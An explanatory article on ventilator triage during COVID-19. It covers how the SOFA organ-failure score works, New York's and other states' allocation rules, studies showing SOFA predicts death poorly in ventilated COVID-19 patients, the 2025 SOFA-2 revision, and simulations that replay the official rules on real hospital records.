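# Severity scores and machine learning in COVID-19 ventilator triage, and the case for rules that staff can explain

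## Ventilator shortages, the SOFA score and the official triage rules

A mechanical ventilator pushes oxygen-enriched air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough unaided. A doctor usually connects it by passing a tube through the mouth into the windpipe (intubation). Staff then keep the patient sedated and adjust the machine day and night. The ventilator keeps oxygen in the blood while the lungs recover, but it does not cure the disease. Without one, a patient who needs it will usually die.

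Ventilator triage means deciding who gets a ventilator when there are too few. In the United States, the rules for it are part of crisis standards of care, the official rules for allocating care when a health emergency exceeds capacity. In the narrow sense, triage is the first decision, whether to give a patient a ventilator. At reassessment, staff decide whether a patient already on a ventilator keeps it.

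When COVID-19 arrived, most of the published American rules ranked patients by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. Researchers have since simulated those rules using hospital records. Some have also trained statistical models to predict who will survive and how long each patient will use a ventilator, and built rival rules from the predictions. A model can rank patients well and still leave a doctor unable to tell a family why their relative lost a ventilator, so clinicians and ethicists have asked for rules that staff can explain. The benefit given up by requiring such rules depends partly on how good the simple official rules are.

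### The feared shortage and the record of rationing

By March 2020 northern Italy had more patients in respiratory failure than its hospitals could treat, and doctors there were choosing whom to treat by age and health. New York City looked likely to be next. On 23 March, Folmer, Abdelmalek and Margolin (2020) reported on internal memos from NewYork-Presbyterian, one of the city's largest hospital systems, in *Hospitals trying to figure out how they would ration ventilators*. A chairman of surgery there expected to need 700 to 934 intensive-care beds within a month, well beyond capacity.

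New York had 8,991 ventilators, including emergency stockpiles, according to a state planning document cited in Vice's *Here's how New York hospitals could decide who gets a ventilator*. Governor Andrew Cuomo projected a need for 30,000, according to NYU Langone's *Prudent Plan Helps Some COVID-19 Patients Avoid Ventilators*. On 2 April, Cuomo said the state stockpile held 2,200 ventilators, about six days' supply at the rate hospitals were drawing on it (KPBS, 2020).

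Buying more ventilators would have solved only part of the problem. Han and Koch (2020), in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, list the obstacles to stockpiling them: too few trained staff to run them, different models in different hospitals, and the cost of ownership, which leads most hospitals to lease.

Hospitals stretched their supply much further than the planners had assumed. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, studied one New York system that owned 263 ventilators before the pandemic, not counting anaesthesia machines. They set the threshold for rationing at 250 patients on ventilators, which was 71.8% of the system's actual peak and implies a peak of about 350. Every patient in their records received a ventilator. New York State had also approved an emergency protocol for splitting one machine between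 patients. NYU Langone's leadership considered this very risky, because infection can pass between the patients and staff cannot adjust the machine for each of them.

Formal rationing was very rare. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, count one case in the city during the spring surge, in which staff followed the exclusion criteria in the state guidelines. The guidelines never had official force. *Ventilator shortages loom as states ponder rules for rationing* (MPR News, 2020) reports that Cuomo said "There's no protocol" when asked at the end of March how the state would choose among patients, although the state had published one in 2015.

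Martin Strosberg, an emeritus professor in the Clarkson–Mount Sinai bioethics programme, describes the result at Ellis Hospital in Schenectady. Its staff wrote a policy that followed the state guidelines and presented it openly to colleagues on 2 April. They could not have used it without an order from the state, which never came. Ellis never ran out of ventilators. But Strosberg thinks it likely that the hardest-hit hospitals in New York City rationed care informally, delaying, diluting or denying it as staff and equipment ran short. If so, patients went without more often than the single documented case suggests, though nobody knows how much more often.

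Alaska and Idaho went further in September 2021, when both activated crisis standards that explicitly permit ventilator rationing. Alaska's SOFA cut-offs match New York's word for word. Activation does not in itself show that any hospital withheld a ventilator, so there is almost no record of what happens to patients when a triage rule is actually used. Nearly all the evidence about these rules comes from applying them on paper to patients who did get a ventilator.

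### The SOFA score

A working group of European intensive-care doctors devised the SOFA score in the 1990s to describe how organ failure develops over a patient's stay, not to ration care. Staff score each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 and add the scores, so the total runs from 0 to 24. A higher total means a sicker patient.

| Organ system and measure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
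| Lungs: oxygen ratio (mmHg) | 400 or more | 300–399 | 200–299 | 100–199, with breathing support | below 100, with breathing support |
| Blood clotting: platelets (thousands per microlitre) | 150 or more | 100–149 | 50–99 | 20–49 | below 20 |
| Liver: bilirubin (mg/dL) | below 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | 12.0 or more |
| Circulation: mean arterial pressure (mmHg), or drug dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 70 or more | below 70 | dopamine up to 5, or any dobutamine | dopamine above 5, or adrenaline or noradrenaline up to 0.1 | dopamine above 15, or adrenaline or noradrenaline above 0.1 |
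| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | below 6 |
| Kidneys: creatinine (mg/dL), or urine output | below 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or under 500 mL a day | 5.0 or more, or under 200 mL a day |

The oxygen ratio is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A healthy person breathing ordinary air, which is 21% oxygen, has a ratio well above 400. Platelets are the cells that start a clot. Bilirubin is a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, and creatinine is one that builds up when the kidneys fail. The drugs in the circulation row support a failing heart or raise blood pressure, and those that raise it are called vasopressors. The Glasgow Coma Scale grades consciousness from 3 to 15 by how a patient opens the eyes, speaks and moves.

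A patient on a ventilator with an oxygen ratio of 90, for example, gets 4 points for the lungs. Platelets are 120 (1 point), bilirubin is 1.0 (0), mean arterial pressure is 65 without vasopressors (1), consciousness is normal (0) and creatinine is 1.5 (1). The total is 7, and more than half of it comes from the lungs. Because 4 is the maximum for the lungs, the total would stay at 7 if the oxygen ratio fell from 90 to 60. If creatinine rose from 1.5 to 2.1, the kidney score would increase to 2 and the total to 8.

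A SOFA score is easy to add up, but its components are often missing or hard to assess. About half of the daily scores that Walsh and colleagues needed for their 2023 simulation lacked a component, most often the one for the brain or the liver. Some 42% of their patients had received continuous paralysing drugs during the crisis period, and staff cannot assess a paralysed patient's consciousness in the usual way. Researchers usually score a missing component as normal, which makes some patients look healthier than they are.

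A patient's score also depends on when it is measured. Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, scored 40,439 American intensive-care admissions from before the pandemic, once using the first values from the first 24 hours and once using the worst. The two scores differed for 60% of admissions, and by two points or more for 18.6%.

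### The New York guidelines

New York first planned for ventilator shortages with influenza in mind. In 2007 the state health department and the Task Force on Life and the Law, a state body that advises on bioethics, released draft guidelines. Han and Koch, who both worked for the Task Force, report that a group of clinicians and ethicists began revising the medical criteria in 2009 and that the Task Force ran 13 focus groups around the state in 2011. The final Ventilator Allocation Guidelines, which are voluntary, came out in 2015.

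The stated aim is to save the most lives, and in 2015 the Task Force narrowed "survival" to mean surviving the current illness. Its members reasoned that predictions of long-term survival leave room for personal bias and opinions about quality of life. For the same reason, they removed several exclusion criteria, including kidney dialysis and metastatic cancer with a poor prognosis. They also decided that advanced age, disability and a do-not-resuscitate order should not be grounds for refusal, and gave health workers no priority.

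The patient's own doctor examines the patient and passes the data to a triage officer or committee, who never meet the patient and decide by assigning a colour.

Step 1 checks patients for exclusion criteria, which are conditions that cause immediate or near-immediate death even with aggressive treatment. They include cardiac arrest that is unwitnessed, keeps recurring, does not respond to standard measures or follows trauma. The other criteria are irreversible low blood pressure, a traumatic brain injury that leaves no movement in response to pain, burns with a predicted survival of 10% or less, and any other condition with the same outlook. Patients who meet any of these criteria go into the blue group, the lowest priority.

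In step 2 the triage officer sorts everyone else by SOFA score. Step 3 is a time trial, in which the patient gets the ventilator for a fixed period and staff recalculate the score at 48 hours, at 120 hours and every 48 hours after that. Walsh and colleagues (2026) give the cut-offs as follows.

| Priority | At triage | At 48 hours | At 120 hours | Every 48 hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (highest) | 7 or less | 11 or less and falling | 7 or less, down by 3 or more | none |
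| Yellow (intermediate) | 8 to 11 | 7 or less and unchanged | 7 or less, down by less than 3 | 7 or less and falling |
| Blue (lowest) | above 11 | above 11, rising, or unchanged at 8 to 11 | above 7, rising or unchanged | above 7, rising or unchanged |

The maximum score for the red category is higher at 48 hours than at triage because a yellow patient may have received a ventilator that no red patient needed, and the Task Force wanted to measure that patient's progress from a fair starting point.

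If a new patient needs a ventilator and none is free, the triage officer may withdraw one from a blue patient, or from a yellow patient if no blue patients remain. A red patient who is improving never loses the ventilator. The officer may not compare patients with each other, because the Task Force feared that existing biases would influence such comparisons. A lottery decides between patients in the same colour group, so a blue patient with a score of 12 and one with a score of 20 have equal chances.

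The Task Force rejected first-come-first-served because it penalises people without reliable transport and people who put off going to hospital out of distrust. Young age can break a tie only when a child of 17 or under and an adult have equal prospects. A family can appeal before staff withdraw a ventilator, but only over a procedural or technical error.

The published guidelines assign no colour to a score of exactly 7, because the red group at triage lies below 7 and the yellow group runs from 8 to 11. Wunsch and colleagues noticed the gap and put such patients in the highest-priority group, red, as Walsh and colleagues did later. The patient with a score of 7 is then red, but with the creatinine of 2.1 the same patient is yellow and gets a ventilator only after every red patient has one.

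Suppose a patient with a SOFA score of 8 receives a spare ventilator. If the score is still 8 after 48 hours, the patient is reclassified as blue and may lose the ventilator, despite being no sicker than on arrival. If it has dropped to 7, the patient becomes red. The patient stays red at 120 hours only if the score has fallen to 4, and a score of 6 would mean yellow. A sicker patient who started at 11 and had a score of 10 at 48 hours would be red, but would become blue with a score of 8 at 120 hours, despite having improved at both checks.

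Checks at 48 and 120 hours suit a disease whose course becomes clear quickly. Han and Koch pointed out in July 2020 that COVID-19 patients needed a median of 10 to 14 days on a ventilator, and advised against applying these checks strictly. Later simulations on New York patients supported their concern.

The guidelines are at least easy to follow. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021), which develops a rival rule, shows that each of New York's three decisions, at triage, 48 hours and 120 hours, fits in a simple tree of yes-or-no questions. A tired doctor can apply each tree by hand and explain the outcome.

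### White and Lo's framework and the other states

In March 2020 Douglas White, an intensive-care physician at the University of Pittsburgh, and the bioethicist Bernard Lo proposed a different kind of rule, which excluded nobody. Each patient gets 1 to 4 points for the SOFA score and further points for illness that shortens life, and patients with lower totals have priority. In the original version, a major condition, such as moderate dementia or moderately severe heart failure, added 2 points, and a severely life-limiting one, such as cancer under palliative treatment only, added 4. White and Lo thus counted the chance of surviving the hospital stay and also the life expected afterwards. New York's Task Force had deliberately left out the second factor.

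Under White and Lo's bands, SOFA scores of 7 and 8 both earn 2 points, so the higher creatinine doesn't affect the patient's priority. Severe chronic lung disease with frailty would raise the total from 2 to 6 and move the patient far down the list. It would change nothing under New York's rule, which doesn't list it as an exclusion. The two rules often disagree. Of the 40,439 admissions that Wunsch and colleagues examined, New York's rule put 8.9% in the lowest-priority group and White and Lo's put 4.3% there, but only 1.6% were in that group under both.

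An April 2020 revision of White and Lo's framework addressed concerns that the original broke antidiscrimination law. In the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for hospitals, the added points apply only to patients whom doctors expect to die within a year even if they survive the acute illness. The drafters left out example conditions so that nobody could use a list of them to make blanket judgements. They also gave some priority to frontline workers and to people from the most deprived neighbourhoods, and used age to break ties.

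Other rules put the SOFA boundaries elsewhere. The versions below are the ones that Walsh and colleagues programmed for their 2026 simulation.

| Rule | SOFA bands, highest priority first | Main other factors | Effect of moving from 7 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 7 or less; 8–11; above 11 | exclusion list | drops a band |
| Saskatchewan | 7 or less; above 7 | exclusion list; ties by pregnancy, occupation, then age | drops a band |
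| Maryland | 8 or less; 9–11; 12–14; above 14 | exclusion list; points for severe illness and for a worsening score | none |
| Pittsburgh | below 6; 6–8; 9–11; above 11 | points for severe illness; credit for essential workers and deprived areas | none |
| University of California | below 6; 6–9; 10–12; above 12 | exclusion list; points for major and severe illness; credit for pregnancy and critical-care workers | none |

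Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues published the fullest national survey, *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*. Two reviewers searched health department websites and the wider internet, and by 10 May 2020 they had found public guidelines for 26 states. Of these, 24 recommended an objective score. Fifteen used SOFA, three used a modified version of it, and Utah combined age, a classification of general physical fitness and estimated survival.

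Eleven states listed exclusion criteria, and three (Colorado, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania) advised against blanket exclusions. Twenty-two guidelines discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another, but Colorado allowed this only after 14 to 21 days, while New York's first check came at 48 hours. For ties, New York specified a lottery, Pennsylvania favored the younger patient and Washington favored whoever came first. A patient's chances could therefore depend on the state where they were treated. The survey covered only public documents, and according to Strosberg, some hospitals refused to reveal how they would choose.

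### Discrimination and calibration

None of the 26 guidelines discussed whether anyone had validated the SOFA score. Researchers test a score for discrimination and calibration, and it can have one without the other.

Discrimination is a score's ability to tell patients who will die from patients who will live. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the score ranks a random patient who died as sicker than a random survivor, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients died, with scores of 12 and 8, and three lived, with scores of 10, 6 and 5. The patient with 12 outranks all three survivors, and the patient with 8 outranks two. The score therefore orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and ordering every pair correctly would give 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding four points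 to every patient's score would not change it.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed death rates. A SOFA score is not a probability, so someone must first assign a death rate to each score. Suppose that 70 of 200 patients with a score of 9 die, and doctors therefore take a 9 to mean a 35% risk of death. That estimate is correct for the 200 patients as a whole. But if 40 of the 100 patients in group A die and 30 of the 100 in group B die, it is too low for group A and too high for group B. If 33 in 100 group A patients with a score of 8 die, a rule that ranks patients by score alone, lowest first, will give the last ventilator to one of them ahead of a group B patient with a 9, who has a lower risk of death.

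Poor discrimination means that a rule often picks the wrong patients, and poor calibration within a group means that the errors fall more heavily on some people than on others. By April 2021 the University of Pittsburgh's drafters considered SOFA to have "poor discriminant accuracy" in COVID-19 and to be "miscalibrated for Black patients", and they named another risk score, LAPS2, as the better choice.

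## How well SOFA predicted death in COVID-19 patients

Hospital records from the pandemic support the Pittsburgh drafters' complaint about SOFA's discrimination, at least for patients sick enough to need a ventilator. In that group, SOFA's AUC was mostly between 0.54 and 0.66, and age alone predicted death better than SOFA in every comparison researchers made.

### Patients on ventilators

In a 2021 *JAMA* study that several later teams set out to check, Raschke and colleagues examined 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia whom doctors had put on ventilators in 18 American intensive-care units between March and August 2020. They scored each patient on the worst values from the 48 hours before intubation, according to NEJM Journal Watch. A triage officer would have roughly the same information. Of the 675 patients, 400 died or went into hospice care. SOFA had an AUC of 0.59, which the researchers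 called "significantly inferior to simply using age", as quoted in ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation*.

Keller and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 on 15,112 patients from 86 American health systems, again using scores from before intubation. SOFA had an AUC of 0.66, and age again predicted death better. *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model* notes that adding age to SOFA improved the prediction, but Keller's team still advised caution about using the score to ration ventilators.

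Both teams tested the raw score. State rules group scores into bands, and some add points for chronic illness, so Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines*, tested the rules themselves. They studied 2,272 patients from a registry of 68 hospitals, all put on a ventilator on their first day in intensive care between March and June 2020. The team used the first values recorded that day and counted deaths in hospital within 28 days. New York's three bands had an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the raw score. An adapted version of Colorado's rule, which adds points for chronic illness, reached 0.67. The chronic illness points alone had an AUC of 0.64, the same as the raw SOFA score.

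Jezmir and colleagues then simulated each rule on pairs of patients, one who lived and one who died. New York's rule ranked the two differently in 51% of pairs, and in 72% of those it ranked the survivor higher. The other 49% were ties, which a lottery gets right half the time, so the rule was correct in 61% of pairs overall, a figure equivalent to its AUC. When five patients were drawn for one ventilator, two or more tied for first place in 94% of groups, and a lottery had to choose among them. Breaking ties in favor of the younger age group raised New York's success with groups of five from 61% to 71%. It added only one or two percentage points to Colorado's 70%, because Colorado's rule left fewer ties. New York's rule produces so many ties because it has only three bands and the average patient in the registry falls in the top one.

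Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied life support in general rather than only ventilators, since beds and staff run short too. Their study covered 7,660 patients at 22 Midwestern hospitals between March 2020 and March 2022, sampled so that 90% had COVID-19. Life support meant drugs for shock, mechanical ventilation through a tube or a mask, or oxygen for patients with a ratio below 200. The score combined each organ's worst value from the 48 hours before life support began. The outcome was death in intensive care or a move to hospice.

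The team fitted its models at 12 hospitals around Chicago and tested them at ten around St Louis. In St Louis SOFA had an AUC of 0.54 and New York's bands 0.51, which is practically a coin toss. Adding age raised it to 0.62. (The abstract gives 0.66, which is the Chicago figure.) Their combined score is

0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA,

so ten years of age count as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 70-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 gets 17.5, and a 40-year-old with a SOFA score of 10 gets 15.7. The 40-year-old therefore goes first, despite much worse organ failure, while under New York's rule the 70-year-old is red and the 40-year-old yellow.

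Calibration by age was worse still. St Louis patients under 40 had a slightly higher average SOFA score (6.25) than those over 80 (5.30). A model using SOFA alone predicted almost the same death rate for both groups (13% and 14%), but 5% of the younger patients and 31% of the older ones died. An AUC of 0.62 is still weak, and Hermsen and colleagues suggest that future models might drop SOFA altogether. Whether a triage rule may consider age at all is a separate legal and ethical dispute.

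### The same score before COVID-19

SOFA predicted death worse than age did in intensive-care patients with COVID-19, but better in intensive-care patients from before the pandemic. Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024), in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, compared the two in COVID-19 patients at five Yale hospitals and in 75,601 American intensive-care patients from 2014 and 2015. Among the earlier patients, SOFA had an AUC of 0.735 and age 0.628. Among the 642 COVID-19 patients in Yale's intensive-care units, SOFA had an AUC of 0.562 and age 0.698. SOFA's poor performance in these patients seems to be largely because it doesn't suit COVID-19.

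Wunsch and colleagues drew their 40,439 ventilated admissions from the same 2014–2015 database, and New York's bands did sort these patients by risk. Hospital death rates were 17% in the highest-priority group, 33% in the middle one and 61% in the lowest. White and Lo's original rule, which also counts life expectancy, separated patients less sharply, with death rates of 21%, 33% and 44%. Of the patients New York would have put last, 39% left hospital alive, as did 56% of those White and Lo would have put last.

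The two rules' lowest groups hardly overlapped. The rules agreed for about 90% of admissions on whether the patient belonged in the lowest group, but both put few patients there, so assigning patients at random to groups of the same sizes would give about 87.5% agreement. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20. Of the 3,612 admissions in New York's lowest group, White and Lo's rule put 1,434 in its highest.

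### Why the score does badly here

SOFA gives up to 4 points for each of six organ systems, but severe COVID-19 mostly affects the lungs. Most patients in the *JAMA* study had 3 or 4 points for the lungs and 0 or 1 for each of the others. According to ContagionLive, the share with 0 or 1 was 72% for the kidneys, 78% for the brain, 94% for clotting, 95% for circulation and 96% for the liver. The lung points do little to separate these patients, because doctors intubated them for poor oxygen levels. That leaves only a few points from the other five systems to tell them apart, and the median total was 6.

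Sherak and colleagues dispute that bunched scores explain the poor results, because scores varied as much in their COVID-19 patients as in the older intensive-care group (standard deviation 2.7 in both). But their COVID-19 group included everyone admitted to hospital, three-quarters of whom never went to intensive care, while the bunching argument concerns patients at the point of intubation. A better objection is that COVID-19 does harm the other organs, sometimes badly, and SOFA's cut-offs may miss the damage.

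Sedation and missing values add noise to SOFA scores. Scoring patients before intubation avoids most of the sedation, but blood test results may not be available yet. Raschke's team excluded 297 of 972 otherwise eligible patients because they could not calculate a score. Jezmir and colleagues had no Glasgow Coma Scale scores, so they recorded only whether a patient's mental state was altered, and even that was missing for 310 patients. When they added back 594 patients with incomplete records and treated missing values as normal, each rule's AUC fell by 0.02 or 0.03.

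The brain component was also a problem in the Midwest. More patients in St Louis than in Chicago had the maximum brain score, and Hermsen and colleagues suspect this partly explains why SOFA predicted death less accurately in St Louis. They attribute the difference in brain scores to local case mix and record-keeping. Sedation may also have contributed, because a heavily sedated patient and a comatose one can get the same score.

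Missing values can also shift the scores of a whole population. Wunsch and colleagues, using the worst values from the first day, found a mean score of 5.5 among ventilated patients in the 2014–2015 database. Sherak and colleagues found 7.7 among intensive-care patients generally in the same database, who should have been less ill. The most likely reason is that the teams handled missing values differently. In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found a median SOFA score of 3 when they counted missing values as normal, and 8 when they kept only patients with complete records. Patients with complete records are sicker, since doctors order more tests for sicker patients. A cut-off of 7 therefore means different things in two hospitals that test at different rates.

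### Wider samples and higher AUCs

In some studies, SOFA predicted death from COVID-19 well. Fayed, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction*, studied 320 patients at a Detroit hospital who were breathing very fast or had low blood oxygen for at least two hours, 111 of whom were intubated. SOFA predicted death with an AUC of 0.883. None of the 81 patients who scored 0 or 1 died, and all seven who scored 12 or more did. *Predictive Value of SOFA and qSOFA for In-Hospital Mortality in COVID-19 Patients* reports an AUC of 0.800 for 133 patients admitted to a Romanian hospital, 13.5% of whom died.

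| Patients | Values used for the score | AUC of SOFA | AUC of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit, severe respiratory distress (Fayed and colleagues) | worst within 48 hours of onset | 0.88 | no comparison |
| Yale, all COVID-19 admissions (Sherak and colleagues) | worst in first 24 hours | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Yale, COVID-19 in intensive care (Sherak and colleagues) | worst in first 24 hours | 0.56 | 0.70 |
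| 86 health systems, ventilated (Keller) | before intubation | 0.66 | higher than SOFA |
| 18 intensive-care units, ventilated (Raschke) | worst in 48 hours before intubation | 0.59 | higher than SOFA |
| 68 hospitals, ventilated (Jezmir and colleagues) | first on day 1 in intensive care | 0.64 | no comparison |
| St Louis, on life support (Hermsen and colleagues) | worst in 48 hours before life support | 0.54 | 0.62 with SOFA added |

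Much of the gap between Detroit and the ventilated cohorts comes from which patients were included. A high AUC is easiest to reach when the sample has many patients who are clearly going to survive, because without them the remaining comparisons between survivors and patients who died are harder.

The Detroit death counts for each range of scores show the effect. Across all 320 patients, they give an AUC of about 0.87, close to the published figure. Without the 152 patients who scored 3 or less, only four of whom died, the AUC falls to 0.73. Also removing the 24 who scored 10 or more, nearly all of whom died, lowers it to 0.63, about what researchers found in ventilated patients. Removing these patients doesn't change the death rate at any remaining score. Doctors narrow a sample in a similar but less exact way when they choose whom to intubate, since few patients with mild illness get a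 tube and some of the very sickest have refused one.

Fayed and colleagues argue that studies of intubated patients skew the AUC because their samples are restricted. This is statistically correct, but the lower AUC is the relevant one for triage, because triage officers choose only among patients who need a ventilator. The restriction also can't explain why age predicts death better than SOFA, since both were tested on the same restricted samples.

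Even in Detroit, New York's top-priority red group would have included 270 of the 320 patients and 36 of the 70 who died. Fayed and colleagues also used the worst values from the 48 hours after breathing trouble began, which for some patients would include time on the ventilator. A lung score of 3 or 4 requires breathing support, so a doctor's decision to provide it can raise the total.

Later scores predict better than first ones. Among intensive-care patients who needed ventilation, by tube or by mask, *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality* reports an AUC of 0.57 for the score on arrival and 0.77 for the average over the stay. The average can't help decide who gets a ventilator, and it includes the days just before death, when organs are failing because the patient is dying. Still, the result gives some support to the idea behind time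 trials, that doctors learn more from a few days on the ventilator than from the first examination.

### The 2025 revision

In October 2025, Ranzani and colleagues published SOFA-2, the first revision of the 1996 SOFA score. They based it on the votes of 60 intensive-care experts and the records of 3.34 million patients in nine countries. SOFA-2 keeps the same six organs and a maximum total of 24, but it changes many of the thresholds and adds treatments that were rare in the 1990s.

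The lung score's cut-offs for the oxygen ratio are now 300, 225, 150 and 75. A ventilated patient with a ratio of 90 scores 3 instead of the maximum of 4, so a further fall to 70 would raise the total. A patient on noradrenaline at 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute scores 2 for circulation instead of 4. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress*, a commentary on the revision, welcomes its explicit rules for cases that doctors used to score by local habit. Patients on long-term dialysis get a set kidney score, a blood-oxygen saturation reading can replace a missing blood gas test, and staff may assume that a missing coma score is normal.

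As a result, many totals are lower under SOFA-2. In the American database that Ranzani and colleagues used to compare the versions, 49% of patients kept the same total, 11% went up and 40% went down, typically by 3 points. A patient who went from 9 to 6 would move from yellow to red under New York's cut-offs. A state that adopted SOFA-2 without changing its cut-offs would probably put still more patients in the top group, where ties are already the main problem.

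The revision hardly changed how well the score predicts death. The new version's AUC for death in intensive care was 0.79, against 0.77 for the old one. *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1* reports AUCs of 0.731 for the new score and 0.732 for the old in 11,892 patients with sepsis (organ failure caused by infection). The revisers' protocol put describing organ failure faithfully ahead of predicting death better when the two conflicted, and the score still leaves out age.

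Nobody appears to have published a test of SOFA-2 for triage. Walsh and colleagues' simulation, published in May 2026, still used the 2015 version of New York's rule.

### What records of treated patients cannot show

The ventilated patients in all these studies got their ventilators through ordinary care, and neither Jezmir's hospitals nor Hermsen's ever activated crisis standards. An AUC from such records measures how well a score identifies the patients who die despite treatment. Triage depends on how much a ventilator improves a patient's chance of survival, so it also requires an estimate of that chance without one. A patient with a SOFA score of 3 might survive with or without a ventilator, while a patient with a score of 9 might have an even chance with one and no chance without it. Ranking by SOFA would put the first patient ahead, even though the ventilator would help the second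 more.

The Detroit records include 209 patients in severe respiratory distress who never went onto a ventilator, and 192 of them survived. But their doctors had judged that they could manage without one, so their survival is weak evidence of what would happen to a patient who was denied a ventilator in triage.

Doctors' decisions also affect which patients die. In Wunsch and colleagues' lowest New York group, 78% of patients were under orders for full treatment around the time they entered intensive care, and 53% were on their last day there. Some of these patients presumably died after a family or a doctor chose to stop full treatment. If doctors are more willing to stop it when several organs are failing, a high SOFA score will seem to predict death better than it would if everyone received full treatment to the end.

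An AUC also compares patients as if they all arrived together and needed a ventilator for the same length of time. In Wunsch and colleagues' records, the patients whom New York would have put last used 10.5% of all ventilator hours, and those whom White and Lo would have put last used 5.0%. Whether giving those hours to other patients would have saved more lives than it lost depends on who else was waiting each day, which a table of scores and deaths does not show.

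## Replaying the official rules on real patients

Researchers study this day-by-day competition for ventilators by replaying a real surge on a computer. They use the hospitals' records, assume fewer ventilators than the hospitals had, and apply a triage rule to the patients.

### How a triage simulation works

A full simulation goes through these steps:

1. Researchers collect the records of every patient on a ventilator during the surge, including daily SOFA scores, the dates on the ventilator and whether the patient left hospital alive.
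2. They cap the number of ventilators.
3. For each day, they count the free ventilators, add the new patients and apply the rule to everyone due for a decision.
4. They count any patient who is refused a ventilator, or loses one, as dead. Everyone else keeps their real course and outcome.
5. If the rule uses a lottery, they replay the surge thousands of times and average the results.

Suppose a hospital's two ventilators are both in use when a third patient arrives. In the records, all three patients got a ventilator, and the first and third lived while the second died. If the rule moves the second patient's ventilator to the third, the simulation counts two survivors. If it moves the first patient's ventilator instead, or leaves the third patient without one, the simulation counts one survivor and one excess death, meaning a death that would not have occurred if every patient had a ventilator.

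In principle, a trial could answer the same question by randomly assigning hospitals to rival rules, but Walsh and colleagues (2026) consider this unethical. A trial would also need hospitals that were withholding ventilators, and formal rationing was very rare. New York City's spring surge suits a simulation well because hospitals came close to rationing but gave a ventilator to nearly everyone who needed one. The records therefore show what happened to treated patients whom a rule would have refused.

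Parker, who worked on a simulation of Chicago patients, warns in *Protocols for scarce resources draw on ethical principles, empirical data* that until "you actually simulate it, you don't know" whether a protocol will meet its ethical aims. *Winning the Lottery* applies allocation protocols to nine invented patients, among them a 92-year-old with dementia and a pregnant 27-year-old. This can show whom each rule favours, but it can't show how many lives a rule saves, because that requires real records with patient outcomes.

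Many simulations draw small groups of patients at random from the whole set of records and have them compete for ventilators as if they had all arrived together, instead of replaying the records day by day. Walsh and Pradhan (2023), in *The Importance of Incorporating Patient Throughput in Crisis Standards of Care Simulations*, measured the distortion this causes. Of 911 ventilated COVID-19 patients in one New York system, 573 (63%) were on a ventilator during the two weeks when rationing would have applied. Maryland's rule would have lowered the priority of 44 of the 911 for chronic illness, but only 17 of those 44 (39%) fell within the two weeks. The University of California's rule would have done so for 106 patients, of whom 43 fell within the two weeks. Patients at the height of the surge had less chronic illness than those before and after, so a simulation that pools everyone overstates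 how often these parts of a rule apply.

### New York's rule on New York's patients

Researchers at three New York City hospitals in one academic medical centre drew a random sample of 205 from the 1,002 adults intubated there between 25 March and 29 April 2020. They scored each patient at intubation, at 48 hours and at 120 hours, using the state's cut-offs. At least once, 117 patients (57%) fell into the blue group, which made them candidates for being refused a ventilator or having it withdrawn. Of the 65 patients in the sample who survived, 28 (43%) had been in the blue group, so the rule would have put them at risk of losing their ventilators.

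The rule picked out sicker patients. Among those ever classed as blue, 76% died, compared with 58% of the others. The team estimated that if all 117 ventilators had gone to other patients, 48 of the new patients would have lived, a net gain of 20 lives. But the estimate assumes that the new patients would survive about as often as those who were never classed as blue (41%), and nobody can identify those patients on arrival. At the sample's overall survival rate of 32%, about 37 of the new patients would live, a net gain of nine.

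The sample also ended at 120 hours, when many COVID-19 patients still had a long time left on the ventilator. A larger analysis followed 884 COVID-19 patients at another New York system through the later checks. In this replay, every red or yellow patient got a ventilator and every blue patient lost theirs, regardless of how many machines were free.

| Check | Patients assessed | Blue | Blue patients who survived in reality |
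|---|---|---|---|
| Intubation | 884 | 121 (13.7%) | 31 (25.6%) |
| 48 hours | 678 | 404 (59.7%) | 136 (33.7%) |
| 120 hours | 226 | 162 (71.7%) | 75 (46.3%) |
| Day 7 | 56 | 49 (87.5%) | 34 (69.4%) |

By day 11 the rule had taken ventilators from 742 of the 884 patients, and 280 of those 742 survived in reality. Only 65 patients survived in the simulation, compared with about 360 in reality. The simulation shows how the checks affect COVID-19 patients when ventilators are very scarce. It is a worst case, because a hospital would not withdraw a ventilator that nobody else needed.

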